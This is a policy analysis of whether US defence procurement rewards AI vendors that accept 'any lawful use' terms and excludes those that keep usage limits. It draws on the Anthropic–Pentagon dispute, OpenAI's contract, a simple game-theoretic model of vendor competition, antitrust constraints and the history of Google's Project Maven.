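# Whether defence procurement rewards permissive AI companies and excludes safety-focused ones

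## How armed forces buy AI models and how vendors limit their use

Defence procurement is how armed forces acquire goods and services. Since late 2024, US defence agencies have used it to obtain general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. These models are trained on very large bodies of text. They can answer questions, write code and, with access to software tools, carry out tasks on their own. The companies that make them also sell them to the public, and set conditions on how customers may use them that differ from company to company.

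In January 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use" of a model. Within two months it broke with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its last two conditions. The break strengthened a claim about the whole market, that contracts go to the companies with the fewest limits, companies that keep limits lose their place, and the terms the permissive companies accept become the working rules for military AI. The Pentagon holds that it, not any private company, must decide what its AI tools are fit to do. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, argues in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that most commentary on both sides misunderstands how the government buys AI.

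### What the Pentagon buys

Soldiers and analysts rarely receive a general-purpose model as a standalone product. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes military AI as an enabling technology built into platforms, systems and processes. One weapon system may have separate AI components for fusing sensor data, predicting maintenance needs and navigating. A force can therefore acquire AI with a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that serves several systems at once. Procurement typically has six phases, which are stating an operational need, writing technical specifications, searching for suppliers, selecting one, taking delivery and conducting a final review. These phases often overlap and repeat for AI-heavy systems, so a buyer can renegotiate the terms of a model that its staff already use.

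One company may develop an AI model, a second host it and a third build it into the finished application, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The clause, from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, may make the third company responsible for a model it does not control.

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon has made public how its Claude models reach the government through other companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis software company. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partner platforms. Other firms connect Claude to their own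 products through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and then sell those products to the government.

The same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and compare the model's answers to realistic prompts against baselines and human answers. Once they approve the model, it stays as it is. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A newer version must replace the whole model and go through the testing again.

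### Who sets the terms, and what the public can see

According to Tillipman, the most common way to buy AI models is a commercial purchase under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for government buying. Agencies must buy commercial products where these meet their needs, and must accept the licence that a software vendor customarily offers the public, so far as it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. Vendors generally do not have to grant wider rights unless both sides agree. The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, the DFARS, contains the same rule. Under its section *227.7202-1 Policy*, defence buyers take the public licence unless it conflicts with procurement law or does "not otherwise satisfy user needs". Under *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, the government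 has only the rights in the licence and must negotiate for any others.

On this route, the vendor's acceptable use policy is the starting text, and a ban on weapons work is an ordinary licence term. The exception for user needs seems to let the Pentagon decide that a licence with limits falls short of its needs and buy elsewhere, although it does not let the Pentagon rewrite the licence. The Pentagon can use this exception to demand "any lawful use" terms across the department without forcing any vendor to sign.

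Agencies have even less room to bargain in two cases. When an agency switches on an AI feature such as Microsoft Copilot within an existing enterprise deal, the old agreement governs, and changing the AI terms means reopening the whole deal. When it orders from GSA's government-wide schedule, it gets the terms GSA negotiated. Agencies that want tailored terms can use negotiated procurement under FAR Part 15, but Tillipman observes that they often avoid it for AI because it is slow.

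Under Part 12, the public can see the early stages of a purchase. Above a set value, an agency publishes a notice with a description, the line items and the standard clauses, and it must justify in writing any restriction on competition. Anyone can read the vendor's ordinary terms on its website, but the notice need not include a licence addendum that the parties negotiate afterwards. Practice can also fall short of the rules. In *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, Wakeman (2026) reported on a memo that ordered agencies to find uses for Palantir's software but did not mention the justifications that sole-source work requires.

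The Pentagon uses other transaction agreements (OTs), which are exempt from most standard procurement rules, for research, prototypes and some production. No default licence applies and the parties negotiate every term, so a vendor can include limits on use and an agency can negotiate to remove them. When OpenAI announced its June 2025 agreement, it said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. By mid-July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each had an OT worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

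The Pentagon obligated over $16 billion under prototype other transaction agreements (OTs) in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The public gets a short notice for each agreement. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, reproduces the notice for OpenAI's June 2025 agreement. The notice lists the value, the sum committed at signing, the place of work and an estimated completion date, and has one sentence about prototype "frontier AI capabilities". It contains no licence and no usage terms.

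A model's developer is furthest from the buyer when another contractor resells the model. The developer agrees terms with the platform company, which has its own contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon's platform partners, for example, agreed to Anthropic's defence-specific usage policy, and a senior Pentagon official who later complained about Anthropic's conduct referred to the terms of "their existing contract with our Prime contractor". Outsiders can see, at most, the award to the platform company.

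The Pentagon also has only partial information about its AI supply chain. Under October 2026 guidance on politically neutral AI, its buyers may require contractors to hand over acceptable use policies and details of safeguards, and the guidance also covers subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. But the information available will vary with a contractor's role in the software supply chain, according to one attachment described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which cites the trade news site DefenseScoop.

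### Three kinds of vendor limit

A vendor can try to prevent a particular military use of its model by forbidding that use in writing, building the model to resist it, or keeping control of the machines that run the model.

A usage restriction is a term in a policy or contract that rules out certain uses. Its effectiveness depends on the customer's good faith and the vendor's chances of learning about a breach. A restriction that repeats existing law forbids nothing new, but Tillipman points out that it can change the remedies, because the vendor can then treat an unlawful use as a breach of contract. An "any lawful use" clause removes restrictions that go further than the law. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, the clause also shifts the job of managing risk to the government while retirements, buyouts and job cuts are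 shrinking the workforce that would do it.

Technical safeguards are limits in the model or its hosting: trained refusals, filters that block requests, and monitoring that flags them. They can restrict a customer even when nobody intended it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court record contains no sign that anyone had intended to restrict the agency.

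The last kind is control over hosting and updates. Whoever runs the servers can monitor how customers use a model, change its filters and cut off access. A vendor may lose these abilities if it delivers its model for others to run on a classified network (a government network cleared for secret information).

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, such as a drone selecting and attacking targets without anyone approving the strike, even where the law allowed it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic had few technical means of enforcing it. Claude Gov kept some of the commercial model's protections, but its monitor only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and could not block anything. Anthropic also had no control over the model once it was deployed.

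The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, according to the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract bans the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so a change of policy might narrow the ban. OpenAI says the contract ties the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, but Tillipman finds only limited support for that in the published text. The company makes much stronger claims about its other safeguards. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, serves the models only from the cloud and has security-cleared staff involved. It reasons that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device itself.

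This is OpenAI's own account, and the parties have not published the language that would settle which provision takes precedence when a safety filter blocks a lawful use. The hosting argument also looks weaker than OpenAI suggests, since a weapon with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre. Still, Anthropic appears stricter than OpenAI if only their contracts are compared, but less strict if only their server arrangements are.

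### "Permissive" and "safety-focused"

One-word labels for vendors are risky, and the two in common use describe different things. "Permissive" describes how much a company lets its customer do. A permissive vendor accepts the "any lawful use" clause with few or no binding limits of its own, and vendors can be more or less permissive. "Safety-focused" describes a company's general attitude to risk. Such a company presents reducing risk as one of its main purposes and keeps some limits even when they lose it business. People dispute this label more, partly because companies tend to apply it to themselves.

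Safety research and limits on military use are separate matters. A company could test its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and still sell them for choosing bombing targets, while another could refuse all weapons work and do no safety research. Anthropic is therefore hard to place on a single scale from permissive to safety-focused. A co-founder says that he and his colleagues started it to put safety at the centre of AI development. By January 2026, however, its defence policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and in negotiations it agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions. It opposed lethal autonomy on the grounds that present models are unreliable, which is a narrower objection than a refusal to arm anyone. OpenAI accepted the clause and says that it will not remove key technical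 safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

Public terms of service give a rough indication of how permissive a vendor is. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five vendors as they stood in November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had provisions against developing weapons and against surveillance and law-enforcement uses. Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had no such categories, though Google had one clause on tracking people without consent. The paper took its categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own terms, which makes those two more likely to appear restrictive. Military customers may also agree to terms quite different from the public ones, as the less restrictive policy for Claude Gov shows.

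### A claim in three parts

The claim about the market is really three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others.

The first is selection, in which the Pentagon picks permissive vendors. It would be supported if, among vendors of similar ability seeking similar work, those with fewer limits tended to win. The evidence would be strongest if this pattern began after January 2026, when the Pentagon changed its terms but the field of vendors stayed much the same. Awards to vendors that keep real limits would count against selection, as would signs that price, performance or existing security approvals decided who won. The mid-2025 awards already count against it. Only two of the four companies had weapons provisions in the public terms that Davidson and colleagues read a few months later, but all four received the same award ceiling.

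A vendor is excluded only if it loses access to work beyond the contract in dispute. This can happen through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the government bar a supplier's products from defence systems and from contractors' defence work. Losing the contract itself is not enough. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that everyone in the Anthropic case, including the company, agreed that the Pentagon may stop using Claude and find a vendor that allows all lawful uses. The claim that defence procurement excludes safety-focused companies would be supported if a capable vendor lost this wider access because of its limits on use, but that cause is hard to establish. In August 2026 the same court concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. If that is right, a vendor with identical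 limits that was less publicly critical might have kept its access. The claim would also weaken if other restrictive vendors kept selling to the Pentagon, or if federal agencies kept using the excluded company's models.

Permissive terms have spread if they appear outside the contracts where they began, whether in other vendors' agreements, public usage policies, subcontracts, civilian agencies or allied armed forces. Timing matters, because a vendor that loosened its policy in 2024 was not responding to a demand made in 2026. Contract wording alone could mislead, since a vendor may sign a permissive clause but keep its filters and control of its servers. Later contracts in which vendors win new limits, or limits that governments write themselves, would be evidence against the spread of permissive terms.

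### The limits of procurement data

Four companies held the 2025 agreements, and the Pentagon has broken with one. With so few companies, no statistical test can separate the effect of a company's limits on use from that of its price, its politics or the quality of its model, so the evidence has to come from comparing a few cases closely.

The documents in those cases are incomplete, and interested parties chose much of what is public. OpenAI selected the excerpts it published. Much of what is known about Anthropic's terms comes from its lawsuit, and the court's account of how Claude works on defence systems draws heavily on declarations by Anthropic staff. Those declarations are one side's testimony, but they are stronger evidence than a press release because the government did not rebut them on the main technical points.

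Announced contract values are also a poor guide, because they usually give the ceiling, the most the government may spend. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's June 2025 award was worth up to $200 million, with just under $2 million committed at signing ($1,999,998 in the Pentagon's notice), or about 1 per cent of the ceiling. Four months later US Cyber Command signed a $3.5 million OT with OpenAI for AI training and, by HigherGov's record, committed all of it, more than the June award had committed at signing. GAO found that the Pentagon does not systematically record when a prototype leads to a standard production contract, so the department cannot say how far its prototype agreements have turned into lasting purchases.

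## Why competition for contracts might wear down vendor limits

An agreement that commits less than $2 million at signing gives a company little reason to rewrite its policies. But companies that sell to the Pentagon are also competing for any larger contracts that follow, and the argument that procurement wears down vendor limits starts from this competition.

Axios' *AI policy's new power center* notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer. Several companies can sell it a capable model. The Pentagon values freedom of use, so each restriction makes a model worth less to it. A vendor that keeps a restriction its rivals don't have is therefore offering a worse deal at the same price, and it will lose work until it drops the restriction or settles for other customers. Once one vendor drops the restriction, the next has fewer companies holding out alongside it.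 This can happen even if nobody dislikes safety, because the Pentagon need only prefer fewer conditions, as most buyers do.

### A model with invented numbers

The buyer's side of the argument comes down to a subtraction. The Pentagon picks the vendor with the highest score:

score = quality − price − restriction penalty

Quality here means what the model is worth to the Pentagon in dollars, and the penalty is what the Pentagon would pay to be rid of the vendor's restrictions. A vendor, for its part, drops a restriction when

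increase in the chance of winning × profit on the contract > lost customers + lost staff + cost to principle

The last term is the amount of money the company's leaders would give up rather than break a commitment. Accountants couldn't measure it, but leaving it out would mean assuming that companies have no principles. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that vendor A bans the use of its model in autonomous weapons, while vendor B accepts any lawful use. Each model is worth $100 million to the Pentagon and is priced at $60 million, but the Pentagon counts A's ban as a $25 million drawback. A's offer therefore has a net value of $15 million and B's has a net value of $40 million, so B wins. A cannot profitably win by cutting its price, because it would need a cut of more than $25 million and its whole profit on the contract is $20 million. If A drops the ban, the two vendors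 tie, and A has an even chance of earning the $20 million, which is worth $10 million on average. A expects dropping the ban to cost it $3 million in profit from customers who liked the ban and $2 million to replace staff who resign, and its leaders value the breach of principle at another $2 million. The $10 million expected gain exceeds the $7 million loss, so A drops the ban.

If A had a better model, worth $130 million, it would score 45 with its ban in place and win. Dropping the ban at the same price would then gain A nothing and cost it $7 million. In general, the restrictive vendor wins when its lead in quality exceeds the penalty plus any difference in price.

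With a large enough lead, A can win the contract despite its ban, but the ban limits how much it can charge. Without the ban, A could charge almost $30 million more before B caught up, compared with less than $5 million more with the ban. A market leader that can set its own price therefore still loses potential revenue by keeping its restriction, and so has a reason to drop it.

### When the pressure fails

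Sources disagree about whether any vendor has a lead of this kind. Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official conceded in February 2026 that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly, because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Three weeks later, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that the top models perform about equally and that users prefer the best to the tenth-best only about six times in ten. They could both be right, because rivals can match a model's general ability within months, but security approvals and links to military software take time. Anthropic entered the classified networks first, but that kind of lead shrinks as rivals get the same approvals.

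Defence work may also be too small to matter. If A earns $1 billion in profit from other customers, losing 1 per cent of it would cancel the $10 million it hoped to gain. The Pentagon is not always an attractive customer, either. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites a national commission's finding that the department is so slow and bureaucratic that trying to work with it is economically irrational for many start-ups. The department therefore has to attract vendors as well as choose among them.

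Companies sometimes give up revenue on the scale of a large defence contract. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. But the US government had reason to welcome that decision, so it is weak evidence of how much revenue the company would give up to keep a limit the government opposes.

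The size of a contract understates the pressure on a vendor to drop its limits if the buyer can also damage the vendor's other business. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the threatened supply chain risk designation of Anthropic as a "secondary boycott" because it would also press the Pentagon's contractors to drop the company. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of losing a tenth of A's $1 billion adds $10 million to the expected cost of keeping the ban, as much as A stood to gain from the contract itself.

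A restriction can also bring in customers and help keep staff. Schneier and Sanders think the value of Anthropic's public stand to its brand is quite possibly greater than the value of the lost contracts. Before the break, Fortune (2026) reported speculation that some Anthropic employees would resign if the company gave in. Both effects give a vendor reason to keep a limit, but only if the public can see the limit and customers and staff have better alternatives. The last vendor to drop a ban will probably lose fewer customers and staff than the first, because they will have fewer such alternatives.

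### Why vendors struggle to hold a limit together

If every vendor keeps the same limit, none of them is at a disadvantage. With the original numbers, if both vendors ban autonomous weapons, A and B each score 15 and have an even chance of winning the contract. But either can do better by dropping its ban first. The table shows A's expected result in millions of dollars, after subtracting the $7 million cost if it drops the ban.

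| | B keeps its ban | B drops its ban |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its ban | 10 | 0 |
| A drops its ban | 13 | 3 |

A comes out ahead by dropping its ban whatever B does, and the same is true of B if its costs are similar. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both companies drop their bans. Because there is still only one contract to win, they finish with $3 million each when they could have had $10 million each by keeping the bans.

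Employees of Google and OpenAI warned of this danger in an open letter in February 2026. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" and asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI reached its own deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. That speed is consistent with the table, although OpenAI's claims about its technical safeguards make it debatable how much the company gave up.

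Repeated dealings might preserve a shared limit, since a vendor that abandons it today could suffer for it later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking AI firms that continuously choose how fast to develop. Once the more advanced firm's capabilities pass a safety threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, only restraint is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone. At intermediate levels, either can happen.

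This restraint comes from a loss that both firms would share. Vendors have much less of this kind of reason to keep limits on military use, because when a model helps to hit the wrong target or track innocent people, most of the harm falls on people outside the market. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, since a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Unpublished contract terms probably have a similar effect, because a vendor cannot easily tell what its rivals have conceded.

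A binding agreement between vendors would remove the temptation to weaken limits to win contracts, but US competition law makes one risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts condemn some of these, such as deals between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the rule to a joint pause in AI development. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact is riskier because the features that would make it work, such as verification and consequences for defectors, also help to prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy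 of the Act.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) is about development rather than terms of use. A pact to refuse the Pentagon certain uses would restrict what vendors sell, not how much they develop, and a court might treat it more leniently. It would still be an agreement between competitors about what a customer can buy. Companies also have less official guidance than before, because the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 (Felstead, 2026).

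Current and former enforcers doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But the 2014 policy statement that serves as a model covers the exchange of technical information about cyber threats. A proposed carve-out, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says has been added to the annual defence bill, would also protect only information-sharing. Neither would clearly cover a joint refusal by AI companies to sell for certain military uses. Caution about exemptions is reasonable because established companies can use common rules to keep out newcomers. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious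 of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

The fear that competition lowers standards long predates AI. Governments may loosen their rules to attract companies, which is called a race to the bottom or the Delaware effect, after the US state whose corporate law made it famous. The political scientist David Vogel described an opposite "California effect", in which strict rules spread from a large market because producers who want to sell there must meet them. California's car emissions standards are the classic case. In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan say that economic integration can strengthen consumer and environmental standards in some circumstances.

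The evidence for this effect is mixed even in environmental policy, where the idea began. Fredriksson and Millimet's *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (2002) examined the cost of US states' pollution controls between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role.

In Vogel's account, cleaner cars spread because a large market demanded strict standards. The large customer in military AI demands freedom of use, so the same mechanism could just as well spread permissive terms. Axios similarly warns that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems. Competition could also push vendors towards stricter limits if the buyer rewarded them. If the Pentagon decided that a ban on autonomous weapons was worth $25 million to it, the penalty in the example would become a bonus, and A would win with a model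 no better than B's.

Formal models of AI competition also give mixed results on whether it reduces safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe. But Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition can have the opposite effect on companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the company that supplies the model may invest too little because others get part of the benefit. These results concern investments that make a product safer, which a military buyer may well want, so they are less reassuring about whether a vendor will keep a ban on something the buyer wants to do.

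Anthropic built part of its strategy on the hope of a "race to the top". In a post about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) defines this as a race in which companies have incentives to improve their safeguards rather than weaken them. Anthropic considers it a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own in 2023. In the same post, it announced a retreat from its earlier promise to bring the risks from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace".

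Anthropic published that change on 24 February 2026. Two days later Amodei refused to give up the company's last two limits on military use, which belong to a separate policy, even though the Pentagon could turn to his rivals. Under the model, the two decisions could be consistent, because a pause would have put Anthropic behind in every market at once, while the military limits directly threatened its work for one customer. By then, however, the Pentagon had also threatened a designation.

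### Substitution and the buyer's case

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks that Anthropic's stand cannot constrain the government, which "will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". Even a limit shared by every big vendor might not constrain it. Schneier and Sanders note that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so users can run them without the developer's help. In the example, if A and B both keep their bans and score 15, an open-weight model worth only $80 million that costs the same $60 million to run scores 20 and wins. Vendors acting together can keep a limit only while their lead over the best unrestricted model is larger than the penalty.

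The substitution argument is a strong reason to doubt that one company's refusal can function as a rule, but a weaker reason for a company to give in. Replacing a model takes time and money, as the Pentagon official admitted, so a refusal can at least delay a use and draw attention to it. Any vendor can also make the same argument, and if each drops its limits because another company would otherwise supply the Pentagon, together they create the unrestricted supply they predicted.

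From the Pentagon's perspective, "penalty" is a loaded word for a buyer's ordinary preference. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that restrictions on use are extremely common, and that a buyer who dislikes one can find another supplier. Schneier and Sanders call the Pentagon's threats vindictive but otherwise see a normal market negotiation with a customer that also buys tanks and hand grenades. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) raises a practical concern, warning that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what an armed force is able to decide. A force that has planned around one model depends on the supplier's continuing consent, and a buyer can reasonably weigh that dependence when awarding contracts.

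The broader democratic argument is that elected leaders and military commanders should make operational decisions. Pentagon officials hold this view, according to eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications*, and Rozenshtein agrees with the principle. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. Amodei accepts much of this argument, including that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it has the right to choose its contractors.

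He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because the models are unreliable, so this restriction resembles a manufacturer's load limit more than a veto over missions. His objection to mass domestic surveillance fits the F-35 comparison less well. He argues that the law has not caught up with AI, since the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The claim that elected governments should set the limits is much more persuasive where they have set some. According to Rozenshtein, Congress has imposed some reporting requirements but no substantive rules on what the military may use AI for.

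He wants Congress, rather than vendors, to fill the gap by writing the rules, because legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. He also asks readers to imagine a president in 2029 who wants to stop using xAI's technology because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Anyone who wants that president to be free to change supplier must allow the current Pentagon the same freedom.

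## From Google's exit from Project Maven to the $200 million awards, 2018 to 2025

In the first big dispute over military AI, the supplier chose to leave. Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2018 after its staff protested. The Pentagon hadn't objected to Google's limits on military work, because Google had not yet published any. Google then set limits and kept seeking defence contracts under them. Its record over the next seven years is early evidence on whether the Pentagon shuts out companies with limits.

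### The Maven contract and the staff revolt

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The software picked out people, vehicles and other objects so that analysts knew where to look. Special operators in Somalia disconnected an early version because they found it useless, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the programme. The software later helped them at times, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

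Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black, who worked on defence sales, put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She expected spending to grow to $250 million a year.

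Google's parent company took in more than $130 billion in 2018, so the $15 million mattered far less than the work that might follow. Black linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial cloud servers, and wrote that the department was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". The competition argument starts from this kind of incentive.

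Google's role in Project Maven became public in March 2018. By April, about 4,000 employees had signed a petition against it (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). By June, the petition had more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 people had resigned (Firstpost). The petition asked Google to cancel the contract and give up "warfare technology" altogether. On 1 June, Greene told her division that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, 2018).

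A few days later Google published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but not military work in general. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, wrote in a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, health care, and search and rescue.

Google's managers wanted the Maven contract and the pressure for limits came from its staff, so "safety-focused" does not describe the company well in 2018. The case can still show how the Pentagon treated a vendor that refused some work, which is the main subject of the exclusion claim.

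### Who took over, and what Maven was worth

Project Maven continued, partly with Google's help. Walker wrote that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor. According to Kraus, the Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with a different company maintaining them. The maintenance stopped in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended the work.

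Several other firms did similar work. Anduril, a defence start-up, had won a Maven contract in 2018, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). DatacenterDynamics reported that Microsoft received $30 million from 2019, and Amazon $20 million from 2020, under contracts for identifying objects in aerial footage. Amazon had competed for the original Maven work and already ran part of the programme on its servers.

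Palantir is the company most often named as Google's successor. The Next Web (2019) relayed a report that Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes Palantir as stepping in shortly after Google left. However, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson (2023) questions whether Palantir and Anduril took over from Google, because public records do not make clear what roles Amazon and Microsoft continued to play.

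The disagreement partly comes from treating two products as one. Google supplied image-recognition software, which finds objects such as trucks in video. Palantir mainly supplied a platform that puts those detections on a map alongside other intelligence and lets officers choose targets and assign weapons to them. Palantir began work on a prototype in 2018, while Google was still under contract. The prototype beat its rivals and became the Maven Smart System. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the programme's support "brought Palantir back to life".

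Poulson traced a $91.2 million Palantir contract for Maven that ran from September 2020 to November 2022. In 2023 the Pentagon made a further $13 million purchase without competition, saying that rival systems lacked the necessary data connections. In May 2024 Palantir signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. Four months later it received another, worth $99.8 million, to extend Maven access to every military service, according to GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024).

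In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) said the increase was in anticipation of future demand and that "no acquisition decisions have been made".

Spread over five years, the new ceiling comes to about $255 million a year, close to the $250 million in Black's email. Black's figure seems to be the Pentagon's budget for the programme, not Google's share of it. He wrote that "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", and the Pentagon did request $250 million for Maven for fiscal year 2021. Many contractors divided the programme's money between them. Google lost an early position in a programme that grew as its sales team had predicted, but it is unclear how much Google would have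 earned, particularly as the largest contracts went to a platform it was not building.

One member of the Maven team also blamed Google's resistance for civilian deaths. A US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul, and he wrote that they would have lived if the work on drone footage had not been delayed. Better image recognition might well prevent some such mistakes, but the strike came more than two years after Google's contract ended, and the Pentagon had kept Google's algorithms and hired other companies in the meantime. If Google was easy to replace, it is hard to argue that its departure set the programme back by years.

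### Whether refusal shut Google out

In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI principles and because parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications.

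When Google withdrew from the JEDI competition, it had provisional approval to handle government data of "moderate" sensitivity, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, according to Firstpost. People who remember the withdrawal as a sacrifice for principle tend to leave this out. The Pentagon meant to give all of JEDI to one company, so a bidder that couldn't do the more sensitive work had little chance. Black told reporters that Google would keep pursuing Pentagon contracts that allowed several cloud providers (Edwards, 2018). Google may have withdrawn because of its principles, or it may have cited them to make a likely defeat look better.

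Microsoft won the JEDI contract in 2019, Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. The department at first named only Amazon and Microsoft for its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), and later added Google and Oracle, according to Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract*. All four received contracts in December 2022, which the Pentagon announced in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022).

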